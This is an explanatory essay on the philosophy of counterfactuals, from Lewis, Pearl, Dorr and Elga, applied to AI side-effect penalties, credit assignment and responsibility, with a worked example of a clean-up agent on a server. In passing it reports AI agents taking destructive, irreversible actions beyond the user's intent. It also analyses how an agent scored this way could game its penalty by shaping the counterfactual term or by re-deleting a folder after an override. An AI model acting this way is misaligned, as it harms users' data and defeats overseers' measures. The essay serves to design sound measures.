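# Which counterfactuals AI impact measures, credit assignment and responsibility judgements should rest on

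## Why "what would have happened otherwise" is a problem in a deterministic world

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the agent had not run, the files would still be there." Philosophers call the "if" clause the antecedent. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems or judge what they did use counterfactuals for at least three tasks: penalising an agent's side effects, crediting its actions for a result, and holding it or its overseers responsible for harm. Each task compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But if the system and its surroundings follow deterministic laws, the system could have acted otherwise only if a law had been broken or the past had been different, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about which of the two to suppose. The choice also matters in practice,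 because if developers train a system on such a comparison, it can raise its score by changing what would have happened otherwise instead of doing its work well.

### Three jobs and one subtraction

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, can now delete files, send emails and change databases. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) traces a series of incidents to tools like these, whose effects nobody can undo. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, and later described GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday computer tasks and flagged as "collateral" any irreversible effect outside the task's scope. An impact measure turns such effects into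 a penalty. On a live server, however, other programs delete files too, and a designer does not want to penalize the agent for those deletions. A common penalty therefore compares the state of the world after the agent has acted with the state that would have resulted if it had acted otherwise, often if it had done nothing.

Credit assignment means working out how much each action or agent contributed to a reward, the number that measures success. A high reward after an action proves little, because the reward might have come anyway. Lia and Dipta guarded against this in their benchmark by checking that an agent that does nothing fails the task in all 3,678 variants, and they dropped a scenario that did not pass the check. More generally, the credit due to an action is the reward that followed it minus the reward that would have followed some other action.

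Judgements of responsibility also depend on what would have happened otherwise. *Special-science counterfactuals* (List, 2022) gives the example "If Jones hadn't administered the poison, Smith wouldn't have died", which identifies the factor that made a difference to the death. When an AI agent has wiped a database, an investigator asks whether the records would have survived if the agent hadn't done so. The investigator then asks who knew of the danger and who could have prevented it, but the size of the harm to answer for is the loss that occurred minus the loss that would have occurred anyway.

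All three jobs use one subtraction:

score = what happened − what would have happened otherwise

In an impact penalty, the minus sign in the formula may stand for a distance between two states of the world instead of a difference between two numbers. Log files and instruments record what happened, but nobody can record the last part of the formula, the counterfactual term. It has to be calculated, which requires a rule for what to change and what to keep.

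### Determinism, in physics and in software

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the world at one time, fix everything that happens. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why the state has to be complete with the example of a woman who stays outdoors because a bright star has caught her eye. A month earlier, the light that reached her was still outside the solar system, so even a full description of the solar system at that time would not have fixed her decision.

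Determinism is easy to confuse with predictability and with fatalism. A deterministic world can be impossible for anyone inside it to predict, because small differences in a chaotic system grow very quickly. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. A determinist can hold that events happen because of what people do, and that earlier states of the world fixed what they would do.

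In many physical theories, the laws and the state of the world at one time fix earlier states as well as later ones. As Holguín and Teitel (2024) point out in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, if a deterministic world of this kind differed even slightly at any moment and its laws still held, it would have to differ at every other moment too.

Whether the actual world is deterministic remains open. Holguín and Teitel count nearly every candidate physical theory as deterministic, including two of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics, while List regards the matter as undecided. The answer matters less for AI systems than one might expect. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) observe in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* that the difficulty arises in any deterministic model of a system, whatever the underlying physics.

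A computer program with fixed inputs and a fixed random seed is a small deterministic world. The seed is the number from which the program computes all its apparently random choices, so two runs from the same seed make the same choices. The code corresponds to the laws of that world, and the inputs and seed correspond to its initial state. An agent on a real server has more inputs than its developer wrote down, such as the time on the clock and the order in which messages arrive, but once those are fixed too, a second run repeats the first. Suppose the agent deleted a folder at step 40 and the developer wants to know what would have happened if it hadn't. If the developer runs the program again, the agent deletes the folder again. The developer has to either override the decision at step 40, which departs from what the code prescribes, or start the program from a different input or seed.

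### The puzzle

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, sets out the difficulty as a clash between four claims, closely following Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*. Suppose that determinism is true, that nothing ever breaks a law, and that you have just chosen option a over option b. Each of these claims then looks true (the names Laws, Past and Closure are Dorr's):

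- Laws: had you not chosen a, no law of nature would have been broken.
- Past: had you not chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- Difference: had you not chosen a, something that is in fact true would have been false.
- Closure: if two things would each have been the case under some supposition, then whatever necessarily follows from the two together would also have been the case under it.

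Laws and Past look true because nobody's choice between two options seems to have any influence over physics or over the beginning of the universe. Difference hardly goes beyond the antecedent, since one thing that would have been false is that you chose a. Yet the four cannot all hold:

1. Take any true statement P, for instance that it rained in Lisbon on a certain day.
2. By determinism, no possible world has the actual initial conditions and unbroken laws and yet makes P false. The initial conditions and the laws together necessitate P.
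3. By Past, those initial conditions would have obtained had you not chosen a. By Laws, the laws would have gone unbroken.
4. By Closure, P would therefore have been true had you not chosen a.
5. P could be any truth, so every truth would have remained true. This contradicts Difference, provided that one supposition cannot make the same statement both true and false.

The result is worst when P is the statement that you chose a, because it then implies that if you had not chosen a, you would have chosen a.

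Closure, the premise about combining counterfactuals, is the easiest of the four to overlook. Dorr considers two reasons to doubt it. It gives odd results when the antecedent is impossible, such as that if I were a poached egg, every statement would be true. It can also fail for infinitely many premises. On one well-known theory, if history as a whole had not gone exactly as it did, it would still have matched actual history for its first second, its first two seconds, and so on for any number of seconds, although together these statements entail that history went exactly as it did. Neither doubt affects the proof, which only needs Closure to hold for possible antecedents and finitely many premises. Choosing b is possible, and the proof combines two premises, one about the laws and one about the initial conditions.

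Gallow still gives up Closure, arguing that no correct causal model can contain your choice, the laws and the initial conditions as three separate variables, because unbroken laws and the actual initial conditions leave the choice only one value. One model supports Laws and another supports Past, but no model supports combining them. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a reply to the paper, disputes this solution. Even if the solution succeeds as philosophy, it is incomplete for someone designing a score. Gallow accepts that the theory leaves open whether the laws and the initial conditions would both have stayed the same, but a developer who simulates the alternative run has to decide, because the run must start from some code and some inputs.

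Giving up Difference would cause more problems. If every truth would have remained true, then what would have happened is always the same as what did happen. Subtracting one from the other always gives zero, so there are never any side effects, credit or harm. List describes a variant that is no more useful. With the laws and the past fixed, there is no possible case in which John F. Kennedy survives 1963, so every statement about what would have happened if he had is true by default, including that extra-terrestrials would have invaded the Earth in 1964. Any number could then be used as the counterfactual term. People are good at judging which dominoes would have rung a bell had they fallen, and Dorr finds it implausible that these judgements become wrong once the dominoes obey deterministic laws.

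That leaves Laws and Past. The philosopher David Lewis gave up Laws and supposed a small miracle, while Dorr gives up Past and accepts backtracking. A statistical-mechanical account uses probabilities.

In an example from Gallow, this decision determines whether a choice counts as a gain or a loss. Someone takes a bet that pays $10 if the universe began exactly as it did and no law is ever broken, and nothing otherwise. The bet they rejected would have paid $1 under those conditions and $11 under any others. The chosen bet pays out, so if the rejected bet is counted at $1, the choice gained $9. But the person could not have taken the other bet with the same beginning and the same laws, and if it is counted at $11, the choice lost $1. Gallow finds both answers appealing and does not decide between them. A training algorithm would reinforce the choice if it assigned credit by the first method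 and discourage it if it used the second.

In conversation, context usually settles what to hold fixed. Holguín and Teitel use an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Someone could say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used catapults, or that he would have used atomic bombs. Either can be true in the right conversation, but hardly both in the same one. Holguín and Teitel conclude that no rule about holding the laws of nature or the past fixed applies in every context. That may be right about English, but a formula in a training program has no conversational context, so whoever writes it has to state what stays fixed.

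### Causal models, agents and rewards

A structural causal model makes such a statement possible. It is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and from background variables. In the definition that von Kügelgen and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a model has three parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model, such as initial conditions, outside events and random seeds;
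- variables V₁, …, Vₙ, whose values the model computes;
- one equation for each computed variable, Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the computed variables that directly cause Vᵢ and Uᵢ for the background variables that do.

The sign := shows the direction of influence. Gallow's example is a $1 bet on a coin: winnings := bet × coin, where bet is 1 or 0 and coin is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Ordinary algebra would let us work back from the winnings to the coin. The structural equation also represents the fact that the coin influences the winnings, not the reverse.

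The equations must have exactly one solution for each setting of the background variables U. This holds whenever no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables. All the uncertainty in the model is then about U, so the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the settings that produce it. The puzzle applies in full to this model, because the equations represent the laws, the background variables represent the past, and together they fix every other value.

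The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. The agent is whatever selects an action at each step, and its environment is everything it acts on. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action from what it observes and sometimes a random draw. The reward is a number that scores the result, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. The do-nothing action leaves the environment to run by itself. In a structural causal model, the action is a variable and the policy is that variable's equation, so the policy is one of the laws. If we suppose that the agent acted differently after the same observation and the same random draw, we are supposing that it broke its policy.

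### The clean-up agent

Five variables are enough to show the problem at work. An AI agent looks after the disk of a server. Let Q = 1 if the disk is nearly full and Q = 0 if it is not, and let R be a random seed bit, either 1 or 0. The agent cleans up (A = 1) only if the disk is nearly full and the seed bit is 1; otherwise it takes the do-nothing action (A = 0). Separately, a back-up job runs (B = 1) whenever the disk is nearly full. The clean-up destroys 10 records and the back-up job overwrites 6 others, so that D, the number of records lost, follows from three equations:

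A := Q × R

B := Q

D := 10A + 6B

Q and R are the background variables. Before the run, their four combinations are equally likely:

| Disk nearly full (Q) | Seed bit (R) | Agent cleans up (A) | Back-up job runs (B) | Records lost (D) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

In fact the disk was nearly full and the seed bit was 1, so the agent cleaned up, the back-up job ran, and the server lost 16 records. How much of that loss is due to the agent?

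The designer of a penalty, a training algorithm that assigns credit and an investigator after the incident would all take the 16 records lost and subtract the number that would have been lost if A had been 0. But with Q = 1, R = 1 and the agent's policy in force, multiplication gives A = 1. Supposing that the agent did nothing therefore requires overriding the policy, giving the disk more free space or flipping the seed bit. The back-up job also depends on the disk, so supposing only that A = 0 doesn't settle whether that job would still have run.

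## Counterfactuals that break a law: small miracles and interventions

One way to work out what the server would have lost without the clean-up is to keep everything before the agent's decision as it was, override the decision, and let the ordinary laws apply again afterwards. This gives up Laws and keeps Past. Lewis developed the idea for whole possible worlds, and Pearl turned it into a calculation on a model.

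### The standard resolution

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. So one can also argue that if Jim asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis thinks this second argument can persuade people, but not for long. If they are then asked whether Jim's pride is stopping him from getting Jack's help, they say no, because Jack would refuse anyway, and so they are again assuming that the quarrel happened.

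Lewis concludes that counterfactuals are vague and that people resolve the vagueness differently in different conversations. Under his "standard resolution", the past stays as it was, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, he would somehow have overcome his pride despite their quarrel. After someone argues backwards from the present, listeners may switch briefly to a reading on which the past would have been different, but Lewis sets that reading aside.

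A simple recipe for the standard resolution is to keep history exactly as it was until shortly before the time in question, change only what the antecedent requires, and then let events follow the actual laws. Lewis thinks this works for most everyday counterfactuals, but he wanted a more general theory. The recipe doesn't apply to suppositions about no particular time, such as that kangaroos had no tails. It also stipulates that the past stays the same, which rules out time travel and precognition in advance and leaves the difference between past and future unexplained.

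### Nixon's button

Lewis's general theory compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. The theory's verdicts therefore depend on what counts as similar. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that the theory seems to wrongly imply that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been no nuclear war, because a world where he pressed it and a fault stopped the signal looks far more like ours than a world in ruins.

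In reply, Lewis makes the example as clean as he can. The laws are deterministic, the button works, nobody can stop the attack once it begins, and Nixon in fact never presses it. He then compares four kinds of world in which Nixon does:

| World | What happens | Breaches of actual law | Exact match with actual history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button and the war follows | One small | All of the past until shortly before |
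| Lawful | Nixon presses the button and no law is broken | None | None at any time |
| Fizzle | As in the launch world, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small | All of the past until shortly before |
| Cover-up | As in the fizzle world, but every trace of the press vanishes too | One small, one very large | Nearly all of the past and future |

The launch world contains what most people think would have happened, so Lewis looks for standards of similarity that make it the closest. He arrives at four, in order of importance:

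1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the worlds match exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, however much people care about it.

The cover-up world is ruled out because removing every trace takes many different breaches of law in many places. They would have to erase Nixon's fingerprint, the click on a tape recording, the slight warmth of the wire, his memories and the light already travelling into space. The lawful world breaks no law, but under determinism this means it never exactly matches ours at any moment. The fizzle world needs one more small breach than the launch world and gains only a future roughly like ours, which counts for little or nothing.

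Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, describes the four factors as "rigged" to answer Fine. Lewis openly thinks we should use the counterfactuals we are sure of to discover the right kind of similarity, so the example of Nixon's button is not independent evidence for the factors. A better test is whether they explain something Lewis did not build into them.

### Why the past would have been the same

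None of the criteria refers to the past or the future, yet the launch world shares our past but not our future. Lewis explains this by an asymmetry of miracles. A world can diverge from actual history through a small breach of law, but rejoining it exactly would take an enormous one. A few neurons firing differently can make Nixon press the button, but no single small change afterwards could undo all the effects of the press.

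Lewis attributes this asymmetry to a difference in how many things settle whether an event happened. Before the event, usually only one or two sets of conditions suffice for it. Afterwards, its traces spread, and he finds it plausible that very many separate combinations of them would each suffice, given the laws, to establish that it happened. A world that leaves actual history therefore has to break only the few links from earlier conditions, while a world that rejoins it has to break the links from all those traces.

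Lewis uses this to explain why the past seems fixed and the future open, even in a deterministic world. If we had acted differently now, the future would have gone differently, but the past would have been the same apart from the last few moments. He does not claim that this difference between past and future would exist in a world that contained a single atom, where rejoining history would be as easy as leaving it.

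### Pearl's surgery on a model

Nobody can compute with whole worlds, so Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, uses a structural causal model instead. To suppose that X had been x, he replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves every other equation unchanged. He calls this "mini-surgery" and offers it as a replacement for Lewis's miracles. It is usually called an intervention and written do(X = x).

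The background variables also stay as they were, but usually someone has to infer them from what happened. The full calculation therefore has three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Action: replace the equation for the antecedent with a fixed value.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the altered equations and the updated probabilities.

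In terms of time, abduction explains the past, action "bends the course of history (minimally)", as Pearl puts it, and prediction works out the resulting future.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate the steps with three equations, in which U₁, U₂ and U₃ are background variables:

X := U₁

Y := X + U₂

Z := X + Y + U₃

Suppose X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and we want to know what would have happened had Y been 3. For abduction, we solve the equations for the background variables, which gives U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. For action, we replace the equation for Y with Y := 3. For prediction, we compute X = 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Y's cause, X, stays the same, and its effect, Z, rises by one. Without an intervention, the same model allows several answers for Z, depending on which background variables change.

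The clean-up agent takes no more work. It cleaned up, which it does only if the disk is nearly full and the seed bit is 1, so abduction gives Q = 1 and R = 1. Action replaces A := Q × R with A := 0. The back-up job still runs, because B := Q = 1, and the loss is

D = 10 × 0 + 6 × 1 = 6

The server in fact lost 16 records, so the agent is responsible for the 16 − 6 = 10 that the clean-up destroyed. The agent is not penalised for the six that the back-up job overwrote.

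Abduction affects this result. If the designer skipped it and averaged over all the ways the run might have gone with A set to 0, the average loss would be 3 records, because the disk is nearly full half the time. The agent's charge would then be 13 records, and three of those would be a penalty for running on a day when the disk happened to be nearly full.

An intervention changes only what lies downstream of the variable it sets. The counterfactual loss of 6 depends on the disk and the back-up job, and the decision to clean up affects neither. The agent therefore cannot use that decision to improve its score by changing the counterfactual term, although it might be able to improve its score this way if it could also fill the disk beforehand.

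### What Pearl changes and what he keeps

Lewis has to rank worlds by similarity before he can evaluate a counterfactual, whereas Pearl bases counterfactuals directly on the mechanisms that the equations describe and treats any ranking of worlds as secondary. Fine's objection therefore does not apply to Pearl's account, because making Nixon press the button does not require anyone to disconnect it.

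But the modeller has to know what causes what. An investigator who has seen only this incident might believe that the clean-up triggered the back-up job, and write B := A instead of B := Q. This equation fits the incident, since A and B were both 1. But setting A to 0 would now cancel the back-up job as well, so the counterfactual loss would fall to 0 and the agent's charge would rise to 16. Pearl's method requires as an input the direction of dependence, which Lewis hoped to derive from the facts of the world.

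Pearl's method also handles fewer antecedents than Lewis's theory. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, notes that the method's original form excludes suppositions such as "had X been 1 or 2", while Lewis's theory gives every counterfactual a truth value. The paper extends the method to such cases by shifting probability among possible worlds. Without such an extension, an investigator cannot use the method to ask what would have happened if the agent had done something else, because the agent might have done nothing, moved the records to another disk or asked a person, and each alternative could give a different loss.

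Despite these differences, Pearl's counterfactuals still break a law of the model, here the agent's policy. The counterfactual run has Q = 1, R = 1 and A = 0, a combination found in none of the model's four possible runs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore place Pearl with Lewis, among those who keep the background conditions and change the laws.

How much this matters depends on which law breaks. Gallow points out that Lewis must say there would have been a miracle if you had chosen differently. It would follow that if you had decided not to read a certain paper, our best theories of physics would have been false, which is hard to believe and causes trouble when someone offers a bet on a miracle. The law in the clean-up model is only a rule in a program. A developer can rerun the agent with the same inputs and seed, stop it at the decision and force the do-nothing action without breaking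 any law of physics. The complaint about miracles is therefore a problem for Lewis's metaphysics but hardly one for interventions.

### Elga's egg

Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, attacks the asymmetry of miracles with a frying egg. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. On Lewis's account, the closest world in which she doesn't crack it should match ours until shortly before 8:00, when a small miracle makes her put the egg back in the refrigerator. Elga constructs a rival world in which the small miracle comes afterwards:

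1. Take the exact state of the world at 8:05 and reverse the velocity of every particle. Under Newton's laws, events now run like a film played backwards. The egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it back into its shell.
2. This takes extraordinary coordination. Of all the microscopic states that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny and finely scattered fraction lead to it.
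3. Shift a few molecules in the pan. They strike their neighbours differently, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. The egg stays in the pan, cools and eventually rots.
4. Play this altered film in the normal direction. Long ago a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan, and it gradually became fresher and warmer until, at 8:05, it looked exactly like a newly cooked egg. Gretta never cracked it.

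After 8:05, this world matches ours perfectly. Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing it. In this world she never cracked it, and these false traces arose through extremely unlikely coincidences that broke no law. Lewis assumed that a world without the event would also lack its traces until a vast miracle created them. In Elga's world the traces already exist, and the only violation of law is the shift of a few molecules.

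The late miracle is therefore no worse than the early one by Lewis's criteria. Elga concludes that in such cases Lewis's theory fails to make the future depend on the present without making the past depend on it too. Pruss adds, for similar worlds, that if the universe has a longer future than past, the world with the late miracle has the larger region of exact match and should count as closer to the actual world. There would then have been a cooked egg in the pan at 8:05 even if Gretta had never cracked one. Pruss thinks it absurd that the answer to such an ordinary question should depend on cosmology.

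Pruss also offers Lewis a defence, which is that "Gretta didn't crack the egg" describes the absence of an event, and we normally have a particular alternative in mind, an intact egg that she leaves in the refrigerator or holds in her hand. This excludes the slime, but Pruss argues that the problem can return with positive antecedents. In one example, Nixon's button is down although it sits in a sealed container that nobody could reach. A miraculous rise in air pressure could have pushed it down, and a miracle placed just after that moment, with history then computed backwards, might be no larger than one placed just before. Lewis's criteria do better with Nixon's finger because a small earlier change in his brain is enough to make him press the button. Pruss concludes that the asymmetry arises at least partly because people tend to choose antecedents that a small earlier change could bring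 about.

Elga's argument relies on the empirical claim that some tiny local change would disrupt the reversed process, which he makes plausible but does not prove. The way disturbances spread through matter gives good reason to accept the claim, and the argument seriously weakens Lewis's explanation of the fixed past. Lewis ended his paper regretting that he could not connect his asymmetries with the growth of entropy, physicists' measure of disorder. The statistical-mechanical account is an attempt to make that connection.

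The egg example does not undermine interventions. Pearl's method uses backward inference during abduction, but only to work out the actual values of the background variables. After the intervention, the altered equations run from causes to effects, so nothing upstream of the antecedent changes. The example doesn't undermine Lewis's simple recipe either, because the recipe holds the past fixed by stipulation. A designer can still use either method to calculate with a fixed past, but can no longer appeal to Lewis to explain why the past should stay fixed.

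### A thousand cable cutters

Counting miracles creates a different problem for Lewis's account when an antecedent has many parts. In another of Pruss's examples, Nixon presses the button, but a thousand independent devices detect the signal and cut the cable before it gets through. If none of the devices had activated, there would surely have been a nuclear war. But stopping them one by one takes a thousand small miracles, whereas one small miracle in a single neuron could have stopped Nixon from pressing the button, leaving the devices no signal to detect. Lewis's criteria therefore favour a world in which Nixon never pressed the button and there was no war.

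An intervention gives the expected answer. It sets all thousand devices to "off" and leaves Nixon's decision alone, so the signal reaches the missiles. The number of equations it replaces makes no difference. In the same way, an engineer can ask what would have happened if all the safety filters around an AI agent had failed, without having to suppose that the agent never tried anything dangerous.

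### Abrupt changes and run-ups

Keeping the past the same until the last moment also causes trouble. In Lewis's example, a match lies still, a foot from the striking surface, until time t. If the past is held fixed up to t, then for the match to have been struck at t, it would have had to cross that foot instantly. In Holguín and Teitel's example, some people in New York in early July say that if they were at Wimbledon right now, they would be enjoying the tennis. If everything stays the same up to the last second, they must have crossed the Atlantic in under a second, and would be bewildered or dead rather than enjoying the tennis.

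The usual reply is to allow a short run-up, which philosophers call a ramp. History departs from its actual course early enough for the antecedent to come about normally, so the friends in New York book flights and travel. Lewis already includes a brief transition period of this kind. But with a run-up, part of the past depends on the present. Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (1984) gives the example that if Adlai Stevenson had been President in 1953, he would have won the election in 1952. Holguín and Teitel suspect that backtracking may simply be what happens when the run-up is long. If so, there is no sharp line between the standard reading and the one Lewis set aside.

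There is also no obvious rule for how long the run-up should be. Lewis's second criterion favours the latest small miracle available, and Dorr shows that this can give the wrong result. In the example, a bomb explodes and a flimsy building collapses. A small miracle just before the explosion could have prevented both. For the building to survive the explosion, the miracle would have had to come earlier, so that someone propped up the building or moved the bomb. Lewis's criterion therefore implies that if the building hadn't collapsed, the bomb wouldn't have exploded.

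Leaving out the run-up is no easier. Dorr supposes that he was in his kitchen from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. and asks what would have happened if he had begun driving to Princeton at noon instead. If everything before noon is held fixed, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen to the car, and might well have crashed from surprise. Further miracles could remove the surprise, but they would also have to alter other evidence, such as a video that showed him in the kitchen at 11:59.

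This difficulty does affect interventions, because an intervention changes a variable abruptly and leaves its causes as they were. This causes no problem in the five-variable model, since nothing happens after the agent's single decision that could conflict with it. In a longer run, later events can undo the intervention. Suppose an agent writes in its notes at step 12 that it will delete a folder, and deletes it at step 40. If the developer overrides only step 40, the agent may read its notes at step 41, find the folder still there and delete it then. The loss is the same with and without the override, so the subtraction gives zero and the agent receives no penalty.

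The developer could override step 12 instead, so that the agent never makes the plan, but this may also remove useful work that it did between steps 12 and 40. Or the developer could force it to do nothing from step 40 onwards, but then the comparison includes everything it would have done later. These interventions are all well defined, but they can give different scores. The designer therefore has to specify which action the override replaces, when it begins and how long it lasts.

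## Counterfactuals that keep the laws and change the past: backtracking

An override leaves the agent's inputs alone and breaks its policy. A developer can instead keep the policy and ask which inputs or random draws would have led it to a different decision. These counterfactuals backtrack, meaning that if the agent had not cleaned up, something earlier would have been different too. They keep Laws and give up Past. Dorr defends this choice for the physical world, and von Kügelgen and colleagues have worked out how to calculate these counterfactuals in a causal model.

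### Why Dorr keeps the laws

Dorr accepts Difference and Closure for the reasons given earlier, which leaves Laws or Past to give up. Dorr finds both options unpalatable, but argues that giving up Laws has more serious drawbacks than Lewis and his followers realised.

Suppose that Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. In a public debate, Nancy wrongly claims that the law has exceptions. Nobody has put a glass of water on Frank's lectern. If somebody had, and the past had been exactly the same, the law would have been broken somewhere. Anyone who accepts Past must therefore say that if Frank had been given a glass of water, he would have spent his career defending a false law. The same goes for a rude interruption or any other change to the evening.

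A defender of miracles could try to turn the example around by imagining someone whose career depends on a fact about the early universe. But a fact that, given the laws, rules out a glass on a certain lectern billions of years later would have to specify an enormous number of distances between particles to a preposterous number of decimal places. Nobody could state it, let alone defend it for a lifetime. Dorr imagines a scholar, Lavinia, who avoids this problem by defending the claim that the first million years of history, together with the law, imply that there is no glass on this lectern. If the past, rather than the law, would have been different had there been a glass of water there, then the glass would have made Lavinia's career a mistake. That is much easier to accept, because Lavinia's career was spent defending a claim about that very lectern.

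A second argument concerns regret. Mary forgets her passport, misses a conference and meets the love of her life at the airport. Once she knows that they would not have met otherwise, she should be glad she forgot it. If Frank believes in Past and cares most about his career, he can console himself in the same way after any foolish act, because if he had acted differently, his career would have been devoted to a mistake. Dorr thinks it crazy that a correct view of counterfactuals could cure all regret, and sees a similar problem for decisions.

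The contrast between Frank and Lavinia depends on the laws being simple and the past complicated. Dorr would reverse the verdict for a world with a simple beginning and extremely complicated laws. Some AI agents resemble that world, since their policies consist of billions of numbers while the prompt and seed fit on a page. So Dorr's argument is a good reason to hold the laws of physics fixed, but gives a developer little reason to hold a neural network's policy fixed.

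### How different the past would have been

Everyday counterfactuals rely heavily on history. If John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months, but this is true only if he would still have eaten the earlier breakfasts. Dorr replies that such judgements don't need the past to be exactly the same. On Dorr's view, if someone had blinked once more, history would have been "only very slightly different until shortly before the relevant time", and the differences would have been microscopic.

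Lewis doubted that any lawful world could stay so close to ours, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr answers in two steps:

1. In our best deterministic theories, later states depend continuously on earlier ones. Write Φ(x, p) for the state that the laws produce from the initial state p after a time x, and d for the distance between two states. For any period T and any tolerance ε, every initial state p′ close enough to p satisfies d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to T. So if the past is finite, some lawful worlds stay as close to ours as we like until today.
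2. After that, the growth that worried Lewis becomes useful. Worlds that are nearly indistinguishable when a roulette wheel starts to spin can end with the ball on any number. The firing of neurons is similarly sensitive, so some of these worlds should contain the firings that lead to an extra blink.

The first step is a theorem, and the second is a conjecture about how thoroughly small differences get mixed. Dorr supports the conjecture with the success of statistical physics and the study of chaotic systems.

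Some antecedents require changes further back in the past. Suppose that everyone in line for the presidency was in Washington yesterday. It seems that if a big comet had hit the city, the United States would have had no president. But all the big comets are so far away that one of them would have had to follow a different path for weeks or years to get there. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and the politicians would have left. Dorr allows two responses. We can accept that the judgement about the president was false, or we can hold the Earth's recent history fixed, including what the astronomers saw, and suppose that an unlikely arrangement of air molecules bent the comet's light away from their telescopes. Both responses keep the laws, so keeping the laws does not by itself settle what would have happened.

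This view needn't imply that blinking affects the distant past. Dorr points out that anyone who allows a run-up already lets the recent past depend on the present without calling this backward causation. If dependence over a few seconds isn't causation, microscopic dependence over billions of years needn't be either.

Software lacks the continuity that the first step needs. A seed is a whole number, so no other seed is arbitrarily close to the actual one, and a different seed usually changes every random choice from the start. If the agent had acted differently at step 40, the seed would have been different, so the agent would probably have acted differently at step 1 too. To keep the earlier steps unchanged, a developer has to treat each random draw as a separate background variable and change only the draw at step 40.

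### The same equations with new background variables

Von Kügelgen and colleagues keep every equation of a structural causal model and give the counterfactual run its own background variables, U\*. These may differ from the actual ones, U, but preferably not by much. The modeller states how much in a backtracking conditional, P_B(U\* | U), which gives the probability of each counterfactual setting for each actual setting. Multiplied by the ordinary probabilities of U, it yields a joint distribution over pairs of runs:

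P_B(U\*, U) = P(U) × P_B(U\* | U)

The calculation again has three steps:

1. Cross-world abduction: keep only the pairs in which the actual run fits the evidence and the counterfactual run makes the antecedent true, and rescale their probabilities.
2. Marginalisation: add up the probabilities over U, which leaves a distribution over U\*.
3. Prediction: run the unchanged equations on U\*.

Take the earlier model, with X := U₁, Y := X + U₂ and Z := X + Y + U₃, where X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? An intervention gives 3. With the equations intact, U₁\* and U₂\* have to add up to 3 instead of 2, and they can do so in infinitely many ways. Here are three of them:

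| Change | U₁\* | U₂\* | U₃\* | X\* | Y\* | Z\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only U₁ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

If only U₂ changes, backtracking gives the same answer as the intervention, because U₂ affects other variables only through Y. U₁ also affects Z through X, so changing it gives a different answer.

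The backtracking conditional chooses between these answers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues let each background variable vary around its actual value in a bell curve, with variances σ₁² and σ₂² for the first two. With r = σ₁²/σ₂², the expected value of Z is

3 + r/(1 + r)

If the variances are equal, the answer is 3.5. If U₁ hardly ever changes, r is close to 0 and the answer is close to 3. If U₂ hardly ever changes, r is very large and the answer approaches 4.

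Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest properties that a good conditional might have, such as making the actual values the most likely ones and making each background variable's counterfactual value depend only on its own actual value. Many conditionals have these properties. One can also ignore what happened and draw U\* afresh from its original probabilities, or choose a conditional between these two extremes.

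### What the clean-up agent is charged

In the clean-up example, the disk was nearly full (Q = 1), the seed bit was 1 (R = 1) and the server lost 16 records. The policy is A := Q × R, so the agent would have done nothing if either variable had been 0.

- If the seed bit had been 0 and the disk still nearly full, the back-up job would have run and overwritten 6 records. The agent's charge is 16 − 6 = 10.
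- If the disk had not been nearly full, neither program would have run, and the server would have lost nothing. The charge is 16 − 0 = 16.

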